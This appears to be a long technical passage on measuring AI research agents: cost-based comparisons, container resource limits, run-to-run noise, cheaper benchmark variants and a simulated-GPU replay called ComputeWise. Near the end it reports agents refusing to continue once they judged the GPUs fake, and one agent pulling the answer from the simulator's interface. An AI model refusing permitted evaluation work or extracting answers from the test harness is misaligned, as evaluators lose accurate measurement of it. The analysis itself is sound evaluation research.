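The two-hour result may also understate what the experts can do in two hours. All their attempts lasted eight hours, so their two-hour scores presumably come from partway through. Someone who expects to have eight hours might spend the first two reading the code, and would probably work differently with a two-hour deadline. The experts also made only about ten attempts per environment, so exactly when they caught up is uncertain.

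These results are now mainly of historical interest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass rates for newer models, based on public logs from METR, the nonprofit that created the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. The 97% rate leaves little room to measure further progress. Pass rates also don't show whether experts would still overtake the agents with more time, because a pass only means the agent reached a fixed score.

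METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies can now complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They succeed where progress is easy to check, as when they make a program faster or look for security flaws, and are much weaker at work that requires strategic judgment. This roughly fits the experiments formula, since easier checks allow more attempts.

### The expenditure horizon

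An hour of an expert's time usually costs much more than an hour of an agent's, so comparing them at equal time gives the expert a larger budget. The expenditure horizon, a measure from July 2026, compares them by cost. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and the person for larger ones.

Its developers tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

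The calculation starts with what an improvement costs when people make it. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model also estimated the work behind every improvement from the code, and the developers scaled its estimates up to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which they rounded to $2,500. The improvement from spending *x* dollars on people is then:

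improvement in percent = *x* ÷ 2,500

Evaluations can also measure what agents achieve at different levels of spending. In one, six models each started from a record training time of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on model fees and GPU time over five days. Training times vary between runs, so an agent that keeps its best result will sometimes keep a lucky one. The developers therefore re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, and the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared.

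The horizon is where the agent's curve crosses the line for people. For Claude Opus 4.8, this happened at $3,300, where the agent and people would each make training about 1.3% faster. For GPT-5.5, it happened at $2,300, where the speedup would be about 0.9%.

The method assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. If an agent kept improving as fast as people at every budget, the curves would never cross and it would have no horizon. The estimates also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

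| Cost for people to gain 1% | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

With the lowest cost, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. No agent spent as much as $14,400, so that figure seems to be based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have made no further progress after its first $10,000. The human work probably cost more than estimated, because the interviews left out the research that contributors borrowed from and the time they spent discussing ideas. A higher cost would make the agents' horizons longer.

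Other choices make the agents look worse or better than they should. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because each agent had 32 GPUs available throughout. A more efficient harness would get the same results for less money, but this should not change the horizon much because the agents' curves were already fairly flat where they met the human line. Some of the agents' changes, however, were too closely tuned to the contest's finish line to be useful elsewhere. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

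The estimates also apply to a problem where one experiment takes less than two minutes. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, many of them small changes to the same few settings. If each test took a day on eight GPUs, the same 32 GPUs could run only about 20 tests in five days. The agent's horizon could then be much shorter, unless the longer tests slowed people down just as much.

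### Scores at several budgets

The speedrun shows how a comparison at one budget can mislead. At $2,500 per 1%, people would gain 0.4% for $1,000 and 4% for $10,000. Opus 4.8 gained more than 0.4% for $1,000, but only about 1.5% by the end of its run. The agent would therefore lead in a test with a $1,000 budget, but people would lead by more than two to one at $10,000. Either result would be correct for its budget but wouldn't show that the lead changes between the two.

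A time limit can also change which decisions look good within a single run. *ScienceFlow* revisits seven points where its agent had chosen what to do next and tests four options at each, with three four-hour runs per option. At one of these points, the agent had returned to an older version of its work and changed direction. This decision made the result worse in all three four-hour runs, but in the original run it led to a better result after 5.26 hours.

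Plotting scores at several budgets shows such reversals. If the curve is still rising steeply at the end, a longer limit would probably raise the agent's score. If it has been flat for hours, more time is less likely to help, though it still might. Late in a ten-day run on a spacecraft-routing problem, for example, ScienceFlow found a new way to order the spacecraft's targets and cut its best mission from 1,322 days to 573.

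The least compute-intensive way to get a curve of score against time is to grade hourly copies of the agent's best solution, as Chan and colleagues did. This needs no extra training runs by the agent. But the agent plans for the full time, so the early part of the curve can underestimate how well it would score under a short limit. Separate runs for each time limit avoid this problem, and the short ones add little to the total time. Testing an agent at 2, 8 and 32 hours takes 42 hours in total, 31% more than the 32-hour run alone.

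## Processor, memory and time limits that break runs

A run can end long before its time limit if a program briefly needs more memory than the machine allows. Such failures may have nothing to do with the agent's ability. Two laboratories that use the same tasks and start from the same recommended hardware can get scores several points apart if one's evaluation software enforces its limits more strictly.

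### How a container enforces a limit

Most agent benchmarks run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software that usually shares a machine with other containers. Software such as Kubernetes assigns each container to a machine and uses two settings for each resource: a request, which is the amount reserved for the container, and a limit, which is the most the container should use.

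Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains how processor and memory limits differ. A container that reaches its processor limit has to wait for more processor time, so its programs keep running but slow down and may run out of time. Slowing a program down doesn't free memory, so the operating system may kill one of the container's processes when it exceeds its memory limit.

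Suppose a training script uses 3 GB of memory for most of an hour but needs 5 GB for a few seconds while it copies a table. If the script has a 4 GB limit, the system may kill it during the copy, but it would finish with a request of 4 GB and a limit of 12 GB.

If the operating system kills only the training script, the agent sees an error and can try again using less memory. Recovering from such an error is a reasonable skill to test. If the operating system kills the container's main process, the whole attempt may end before the agent can react.

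A container can use more than its memory request when the machine has memory to spare. If the machine then runs short, Kubernetes is likely to remove the container, so whether a run finishes can depend on how much memory other runs on the same machine use.

### From strict limits to none

In Terminal-Bench, agents work from a command line on tasks such as compiling old software or training a small model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a recommended number of processors and amount of memory. When Anthropic ran it on Kubernetes, its scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Anthropic had set the recommended amounts as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, while the leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amounts.

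Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) compares six resource settings, from strict limits to none, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amounts | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amounts | 2.1% | About 2 points higher |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

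Of the total gain of 6 points, almost 4 came above the threefold limit, which leaves about 2 points up to that limit. Chance could easily explain a difference of 2 points (p = 0.40), but not the full 6 (p < 0.01).

Up to the threefold limit, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't close to a correct solution. This can't be established from the scores alone, because errors fell by 3.7 points, and if the true gain was 2 points, about half of the rescued runs succeeded.

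Above the threefold limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer hit an error had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest seems to come from approaches that were not possible before, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory, so which approach succeeds depends on the limit.

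Other Claude models showed the same pattern, though the size of the effect varied. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests software repair, a task that uses few resources. Five times the memory raised scores there by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. The effect could well be larger on tasks that train models, but Anthropic did not test a machine-learning research benchmark.

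### Setting limits that don't decide the score

Terminal-Bench has since tried two ways of setting its limits. One is a minimum, used in version 2.1, which was released in May 2026. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that eight tasks in version 2.0 had limits too tight for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair rule, which says a task should get at least 1.5 times what its reference solution and grading program need.

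This ensures that the limits are enough for the known solution, but another valid approach may need more. In three of the repaired tasks, only the time or memory limits changed. Average success rates rose from 75.0% to 86.7% on one, from 15.0% to 18.3% on another and from 8.3% to 10.0% on the third. Together, these gains add only about 0.2 percentage points to an average score over all 89 tasks.

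Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, has more generous limits. The team ran the tasks with far more resources than they were likely to need, then chose a setting that left the scores unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. Terminal-Bench reports that frontier models rarely or never reach it, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. That model used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

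The team credits Anthropic's article for this method, but the article recommends a less demanding test. It suggests choosing a limit at which the score is indistinguishable from the score at the recommended amounts. The threefold limit passes that test on version 2.0 but would probably fail version 4.0's test, because the score was still almost 4 points below the score without limits.

Buchanan and colleagues object to calibrating limits on any particular set of agents. They prefer a minimum based on the reference solution, plus tests of how scores change with the budget. Sonnet 5's timeouts support their objection, since a limit that suits most current models may still be too short for a slower one. Calibration can also miss small effects. Scores on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard have margins of error of about 3 points either way, so a limit that lowered an agent's score by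 one point could easily go unnoticed.

Correcting a limit after the runs is expensive because Terminal-Bench's rules require new runs whenever the agent's resources change. The 22 leaderboard entries with a listed cost total about $80,000.

### Efficiency as part of the test

A tight limit favors agents that work quickly and write efficient code, which Anthropic considers a legitimate thing to test. Users also care about efficiency, since they pay for the machines and wait for the results. But a single score then mixes efficiency with the ability to solve the task at all.

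Buchanan and colleagues measured how time limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own simple harness. When the limits were 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. More than half of all failed attempts under the standard limits had timed out, so many of these failures reflected speed more than ability.

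A limit is also a crude measure of efficiency. An agent that needs 1% more than the allowed time usually scores zero, the same as one that needs ten times as much, while an agent that finishes in a tenth of the time gets no extra credit. Setting generous limits and reporting the resources each agent used keeps these differences visible. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both solved 58.2% of the tasks, but Astra's run cost about $3,300 and Sol's about $600.

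A tight limit makes more sense when it is part of the job, as in writing software for a small device. The agent then needs to know the limit. Otherwise, it can't choose a suitable approach, and the result partly depends on whether its usual approach happens to fit. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has told agents how long they have.

### Other sources of noise

The effect of the limits is similar in size to several other differences between evaluations.

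| What changes | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the same agent simply runs again on SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs |
| Processor and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from strict to none | 6 points |
| Repairs to defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 12 points |
| Harness for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with standard time limits | About 20 points |

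The gaps in the first two rows are similar in size but not directly comparable. The 6.0-point gap is between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten runs, while Anthropic's 6-point gap is between averages. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a typical single run differed from its agent's average by about 1.5 points, so a 6-point gap between averages is large.

Much of the luck comes from small early differences that grow. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Both runs used temperature 0, which should make a model choose the same words every time, but small differences in how the hardware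 does the arithmetic can still change a word.

The number of runs needed to detect a true difference between two agents is roughly:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of single runs and *d* is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *s* = 1.5, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and 1 point takes 36.

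Like tight limits, defective tasks affect every run, so repeating the runs doesn't help. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though people and language models had reviewed them before release. In 16 tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. Twelve broke because outside software or websites changed, and eight had problems with their resources or environment. Some tasks had more than one kind of problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

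The repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1 points but left the ranking of 19 agents largely unchanged. The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after the repairs was 0.958, where 1 means they are identical. That corresponds to a typical shift of about one and a half places, and no agent moved more than three.

This is reassuring for comparisons between strong and weak agents, but less so for comparisons among the top agents. Snorkel AI lists the ten best entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at between 77.3% and 84.7%. If the leader lost 6 points because of stricter limits, it would fall to eighth place. The stable ranking also doesn't show that rankings would stay the same on different hardware, because the repairs changed the limits of only a few tasks. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show this either, because its published figures cover only one model.

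### Unequal machines on one leaderboard

Terminal-Bench requires every leaderboard entry to use the same time limits. In September 2025, the team asked the developers of the OB-1 agent to repeat their runs with the correct limits (Terminal-Bench, *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts*, 2025), and OB-1 still came first.

MLE-bench lets entrants choose their own hardware. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists the set-ups of six leaderboard entries to put its own agent's results in context. The last two rows show that agent, also called MARS, and MARS+, a version with more hardware.

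| Agent | GPU | Virtual CPUs | Memory | Time limit | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master | One A100 | 36 | 512 GB | 12 hours | 29.3% |
| R&D-Agent | One V100 | 12 | 220 GB | 12 hours | 35.1% |
| InternAgent | One A800 | 32 | 230 GB | 12 hours | 36.4% |
| Famou-Agent | One A800 | 64 | 500 GB | 24 hours | 43.6% |
| Leeroo | One H100 | 24 | 150 GB | 24 hours or $200 | 50.7% |
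| ML-Master 2.0 | Two RTX 4090s | 36 | 252 GB | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| MARS | One A100 | 12 | 220 GB | 24 hours | 56.0% |
| MARS+ | Two H100s | 48 | 220 GB | 24 hours | 62.7% |

None of these agents used the A10 GPU from MLE-bench's standard set-up. They also used different language models and had different preparation. ML-Master 2.0, for example, had practiced on 407 other Kaggle competitions. Leeroo stopped as soon as MLE-bench's grading software confirmed a medal, so it could not later replace a medal-winning solution with a worse one.

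More hardware doesn't guarantee a higher score. Famou-Agent and MARS scored about the same when both used Gemini 2.5 Pro (43.6% and 43.1%), although Famou-Agent had five times as many virtual CPUs and a database of expert knowledge. The comparison closest to a direct test is between MARS+ and MARS, both using Gemini 3 Pro. MARS+ won medals in 6.7 percentage points more of the competitions (standard error about 1.7 points), but it ran two searches at once as well as having faster chips, so the chips alone don't explain the gain. GPT-4o, by contrast, won about as many medals without a GPU as with one.

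For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues ran two other agents on the same kind of machine as MARS, also with Gemini 3 Pro. MARS won medals in 56.0% of the competitions, compared with 37.8% for AIRA-dojo and 32.4% for AIDE. These results are much better evidence than the leaderboard ranking that MARS is the stronger agent.

### Details to publish with a score

Reports often leave out how they treated crashed runs. Suppose 6 of 100 attempts crash and 47 of the other 94 succeed. The score is 47% if crashes count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. Excluding them is fair when a server fails at random, but it favors an agent that crashed because its own methods used too much memory. The choice can matter a lot when many runs fail. In one analysis, Buchanan and colleagues discarded about 27% of attempts because of infrastructure errors.

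According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. Each model's score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 problems.

| What to publish | What readers can then check |
|---|---|
| Processor and memory requests and limits, and the software that enforces them | Whether brief peaks could have ended runs |
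| Number and type of GPUs | Whether one agent could train more or larger models |
| Time limit, what it counts and whether the agent knew it | Whether slow replies or poor planning could have caused timeouts |
| Number of crashed runs and missing tasks, and how they affect the score | Whether evaluators left out difficult cases |
| Number of runs and how much they varied | Whether luck could explain a lead |
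| Benchmark version, harness and reasoning setting | Whether the agents took the same test |
| Tokens, cost and running time | Whether equal scores took equal resources |
| Prior knowledge and the rule for stopping | Whether an agent had help that others lacked |

Anthropic recommends skepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. That threshold is probably too low for leaderboards with hardware as varied as MLE-bench's, given how much MARS gained from a larger machine and a second search.

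## Grading without running experiments, and simulated GPUs

Designers can save compute without shrinking the experiments. They can grade code without running it, use fewer tasks, or replay the results of past experiments. These methods vary greatly in how well they agree with the full test.

### Grading the code and skipping the run

In PaperBench, an agent gets a machine-learning paper and must submit a repository with a script that reproduces the paper's results. Starace and colleagues copy the repository to a fresh machine with an A10 GPU and run the script there, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off hard-coded numbers as results. A language model then grades the submission against a rubric written with one of the paper's authors.

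Each rubric is a tree. The root is the requirement that the agent reproduce the paper's main contributions, and the branches divide this into smaller requirements. The rubrics for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total, each a single pass-or-fail item that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, with larger weights for more important items.

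There are three kinds of leaf. The examples below come from a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget.

| Kind of item | What the grader checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The source code appears to be correct | Code generates a model's predictions on a test set and grades them by exact match |
| Execution | The code ran as part of the script | The evaluation ran in every configuration and recorded the scores |
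| Result match | The output agrees with the paper | Removing one term from the method lowers the average score in every configuration |

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper variant that keeps only the code-development items. Neither the agent nor the grader has to run the code, so neither needs a GPU. Suppose a branch of the tree gives half its weight to code and a quarter each to execution and results. An agent that writes correct code but omits the script to run it gets 50% for this branch in PaperBench and 100% in Code-Dev.

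OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev. On the full benchmark, it scored 13.2% in a simple harness and 24.4% in one that stopped it from finishing early and prompted it to work in small steps. The Code-Dev run used the second harness, so the fair comparison is with 24.4%. The change of harness accounts for about 11 of the 30 points between 13.2% and 43.4%.

The variant cuts the cost of grading from $66 to $10 per paper. Starace and colleagues also expect agents to need half as long when they don't run experiments, which would halve the model fees for all 20 papers to $4,000. With grading, the total would fall from about $9,300 to $4,200. Most of the saving comes from the shorter attempts. Skipping the final run saves very little because the agents' scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours.

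### Failures that unrun code can hide

A program can look right and still crash because of a missing package or mismatched data. It can also finish and give the wrong answer, for example by evaluating the model on its training data. Some methods fail only after hours of training, when the loss jumps. A grader reading the code may catch some of these problems, but Starace and colleagues consider it infeasible to fully verify that code is correct without running it. *SUPER*'s automatic check, by contrast, confirms that a script ran but not that it did the right thing.

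The grader makes mistakes too. In a test on five papers, it agreed with human graders on about 83% of items. It reads at most ten files from a large repository, so it can miss a bug in the others.

Starace and colleagues describe the correlation between the two versions as weak. For o1, the Pearson correlation was 0.48, and the best-fitting line was:

PaperBench score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

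A Code-Dev score of 20% therefore predicts 14% on the full benchmark, and 60% predicts 32%. For o1's average Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line predicts 24.5%, almost exactly o1's real score on the full benchmark. This match is not evidence of accuracy, because a fitted line passes through the averages of its own data. A correlation of 0.48 means that Code-Dev scores account for only about 23% of the variation in full scores. If each of the 20 papers supplied one data point, the 95% interval for the correlation would be about 0.05 to 0.76.

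This correlation comes from a single model. It suggests that o1 was only somewhat more likely to replicate a paper well when it had written good code for that paper. Testing whether Code-Dev ranks different agents correctly would require running several agents on both versions. The ranking could be more accurate than the correlation suggests, because differences between papers partly cancel out when every agent attempts the same 20.

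Scores on Code-Dev have risen since 2025. The best score on Wizwand's public results list, *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)*, is 64.1%, from April 2026, by the HiRAS harness with a Claude Sonnet model. Another harness, PaperCoder, scored 51.1% with a Claude Sonnet model, so the choice of harness still matters a lot. Newer models would probably score higher.

Partial credit is also still a poor guide to how often agents complete the whole task. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests newer models on 93 replication tasks from several disciplines and scores execution and results as well as code.

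| Model, in Claude Code | Average partial score | Papers fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 of 93 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11 of 93 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 of 93 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 of 93 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 5 of 93 |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 of 93 |

The partial scores rank these six models in the same order as the full reproductions, apart from one tie. But they are four to thirteen times as high, so Fable 5.1's partial score of 58% is far higher than the share of papers it can reproduce.

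### Fewer tasks, chosen to be hard

Using fewer tasks leaves each task unchanged, but the smaller set may be harder or easier than the full set, or may favor different agents.

ALE-Bench has 40 problems from AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions with tasks such as planning delivery routes. Nobody knows the best possible answer, so entrants keep improving their programs for between four hours and two weeks. The programs run on a CPU for a few seconds per test case. An agent's rank among the human entrants determines its performance score, which usually falls between 0 and 3,500. The human average is 1,260.

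The lite version has ten of these problems, which a contest organizer chose to cover different kinds of problem and to be relatively hard. For the five from long contests, it also uses only a tenth of the final test cases. The saving matters most for expensive agents. The strongest version of the designers' own agent cost about $100 per problem, and they tested it only on the lite version, for about $1,000 instead of roughly $4,000.

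*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) compared 73 results on the two versions. The Pearson correlation was 0.92, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.87. Kendall's tau was 0.70, which means that, ignoring ties, about 85% of pairs kept the same order.

The slope of the best-fitting line was about 0.7, so a lead of 100 points on the full version shrinks to about 70 on the lite one. Six of the results show how rankings and levels change. The percentages give each agent's position among human contestants.

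| Agent | Full version | Lite version |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, repeated refinement | 1520 (top 22%) | 1411 (top 31%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated refinement | 1352 (top 37%) | 1198 (top 54%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, repeated refinement | 1217 (top 52%) | 1016 (top 73%) |
| o4-mini in OpenHands | 918 (top 82%) | 859 (top 87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands | 909 (top 82%) | 903 (top 83%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini in OpenHands | 625 (top 97%) | 618 (top 97%) |

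The first three agents keep their order, but Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from well above the typical contestant to slightly below. In OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini score almost the same on the full version and swap order on the lite version. Imajuku and colleagues recommend comparing agents only within the same version.

The correlations probably overstate how well a separate lite evaluation would agree with a full one. Imajuku and colleagues calculated the scores for the ten lite problems from the full runs instead of running the agents again, so luck within a run affected both scores in the same way. The lite problems also make up a quarter of the full set, which guarantees some agreement. And 66 of the 73 results come from 22 models that each wrote programs in three languages, so there are far fewer than 73 independent agents.

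### MLE-bench Lite and the easy tier

MLE-bench Lite keeps only the 22 low-complexity competitions from MLE-bench. According to *When Agents Train Algorithms*, a news summary of the benchmark, "low" means that an experienced person could write a solution in under two hours. The smaller set reduces the data from about 3.3 terabytes, which take around two days to download and prepare, to 158 gigabytes.

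The next table gives the percentage of competitions with a medal in each tier. The 2024 results are from Chan and colleagues. The 2026 results are from *Praxist* by Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), who ran Claude Code and their own agent, also called Praxist, once on each of the 75 competitions.

| Agent | Low, or Lite (22) | Medium (38) | High (15) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE, 2024 | 19.4% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
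| o1-preview in AIDE, 2024 | 34.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, 2026 | 81.8% | 76.3% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Praxist, 2026 | 90.9% | 81.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

In 2024, using only the easy tier, Lite, doubled o1-preview's score and multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 2.6. For the 2026 agents, it adds only 12% to 14%, because they also win medals in most of the harder competitions. No single factor can therefore convert a Lite score into a full one.

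The best agents also have little room to improve on Lite. Praxist won medals in 20 of the 22 competitions (90.9%). Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* reports the same rate for Disarray, which led the public leaderboard in March 2026 and scored 77.8% on the full set. An agent that won a medal in every competition would beat Praxist by 9 percentage points on Lite and by 20 on all 75 competitions. Counting only gold medals would leave a little more room, though Praxist already has 19 golds on Lite.

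Weak agents can also be hard to tell apart because they win so few medals. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) ran five small open models on Lite, using only CPUs, and each won medals in two or three of the 22 competitions. A system that combined all five won medals in four. Since one competition is worth 4.5 percentage points, these differences could easily be luck. The share of competitions in which an agent beat the median human entrant varied more, from 9.1% for the weakest models to 40.9% for the combined system, so it is a more useful measure for weak agents.

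The ranking on Lite is fairly reliable when the gaps are large. In 2024, o1-preview had a clear lead on both Lite and the full set of 75. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly ahead of GPT-4o on Lite and about a point behind on the full set, but both gaps were well within the margin of error.

### Replaying recorded experiments

Both lite versions keep each task's time limit, and an agent on MLE-bench Lite may still occupy a GPU for 24 hours per competition. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) replaces the GPU with a simulated one that replays experiments recorded on real hardware, but agents still have to wait for results. The recordings come from a public benchmark of machine-learning methods and the code repository of the NanoGPT speedrun.

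When an agent launches a training script, the script first runs normally on a real CPU, where it imports its libraries, loads the data and splits the text into tokens. When it reaches the part that needs a GPU, a modified version of PyTorch looks for a matching recording by comparing the script's options, its environment settings and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

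If there is a match, the program returns the recorded numbers at the pace of the original run. The agent sees the loss falling in the log and can stop the job early. Monitoring tools report that the machine has H100s. Because an eight-hour job still takes eight hours, the agent has to decide what to run first and what to do while it waits.

The agent can choose among recorded experiments but can't test an idea of its own. If it changes the script and asks for a run that nobody recorded, the simulator usually has no result to return, so it either runs the work on the CPU or rejects the request. Some recordings allow looser matching, by file path or by a checked configuration. An agent that evaluates only part of a dataset may get an invented score, but no task's correct answer depends on one.

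Since the recordings determine the right answer, agents differ mainly in how long they take to reach it. Pakhomov and colleagues divide an agent's time by the time a careful schedule would take on the same machine, so a ratio of 2 means the agent took twice as long.

In one task, the agent must decide which of nine optimizers, the methods that adjust a model during training, is worth adopting. The chosen optimizer must train quickly enough and reach a lower loss than the current one. The files include 50 training runs, but eight of the nine candidates can be ruled out within their first half hour. A schedule that stops those early finishes in 4.0 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end, which took 19.0 hours, about 4.8 times as long. Its answer was correct, and its GPUs were busy 93% of the time.

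The tokens for that run cost about $2. Four real H100s would have cost about $520 at the $6.88 an hour that Pakhomov and colleagues assume, or about $150 at the cheaper rate used earlier.

### Needed work, unneeded work and idle time

Across nine tasks and eight models, agents with no help spent 52% of their GPU time on work the answer needed and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. The median ratio of run time to the careful schedule's time was 1.44, and about a quarter of the runs with a valid answer took at least twice as long as that schedule.

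The designers started with 28 realistic research requests and dropped 12 because agents wasted too little time on them, so these figures don't estimate how much time research agents waste in general.

Much of the idle time came from starting a long job too late. In three tasks, the agent has to fill in a table of results, and one evaluation takes 8.1 hours while the others are much shorter. In one version of the task, an agent that starts the long evaluation first can finish all 40 in about 9 hours. In 32 of 38 runs on these tasks, the agent started it more than an hour in, and the other GPUs later ran out of work. Comparing agents with the 9-hour schedule is unfair because the schedule relies on knowing the length of every job, which the task files don't give. However, a short trial of each evaluation would have revealed the order and taken very little time.

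Telling agents to keep every GPU busy reduced the share of time that a GPU sat free while a job was ready to start, from 5.9% to 0.5%. But the share of unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%, as agents filled the GPUs with runs that could no longer affect the answer. Giving agents a program that started queued jobs automatically had a similar effect.

Pakhomov and colleagues then built a harness that requires the agent to plan before any job runs. The agent lists the jobs it may need, estimates their lengths and names the quickest result that could rule out each candidate. An ordinary program starts and stops the jobs and calls the agent only when a result needs judging. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to find which ways of compressing a language model's working memory kept its scores within two points of the original. After 30 minutes, one method scored 59.96 against 62.42 for the original.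 The agent rejected it, and the program canceled that method's remaining evaluations, including an 8.1-hour one. The run took 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours without the harness.

Pakhomov and colleagues took the median ratio for each pair of model and task and added up the amounts above 1. The harness reduced this total by 82% across five models, from 31.3 to 5.6. The reduction was about 90% for three Claude models, 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures are probably optimistic for new tasks, because the designers adjusted the harness on the same nine tasks. The harness still relies on the agent's plan, and many of the remaining delays came from plans in which the agent underestimated the longest job or set no point at which to stop collecting data.

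### Does the simulation match real GPUs?

No agent worked on the nine tasks with real GPUs, so there is no correlation like those for PaperBench or ALE-Bench. Pakhomov and colleagues instead re-ran 194 of the recorded jobs on H200s, a newer GPU than the H100. All 14 decisions that depended on training speed came out the same. With the original version of PyTorch, 38 of 39 evaluations of the memory-compression methods scored within 1.6 points of the recorded score. A newer PyTorch version changed the outcome of one task, so a replayed answer may be correct only for the software that produced the recording.

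The simulator is less accurate when two jobs share a GPU. It runs each at half speed, but in two tests with small evaluations, real jobs kept 82% to 89% of their speed. Correcting for this on one task lowered Claude Opus 5.5's median ratio from 1.41 to 1.23 and GPT-6 Astra's from 1.29 to 1.14. Both corrected ratios are below 1.25, the level the designers had set in advance as wasteful, so much of the apparent waste on that task came from the simulator.

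Agents can also notice that the hardware is fake. In 3 of the 150 runs without help, the agent concluded that the GPUs were simulated and refused to continue. In another, the agent got the answer from the simulator's interface. The designers excluded these runs from the time ratios, but a run in which the agent noticed and said nothing would be harder to find.

### Ranking, level and planning

| Method | Ranking of agents | Absolute level | Planning around slow experiments |
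|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Unknown; weak correlation across papers for one model | Much too high | Lost, because nothing has to run |
| ALE-Bench lite | Mostly preserved, except among close agents | Too low | Little to lose, since test programs run for seconds |
| MLE-bench Lite | Preserved for large gaps, but the best agents tie | Too high, by an amount that changes over time | Preserved, with up to 24 hours per competition |
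| ComputeWise | Untested against real GPUs | Job times mostly match, except when jobs share a GPU | Preserved, but only for recorded experiments |

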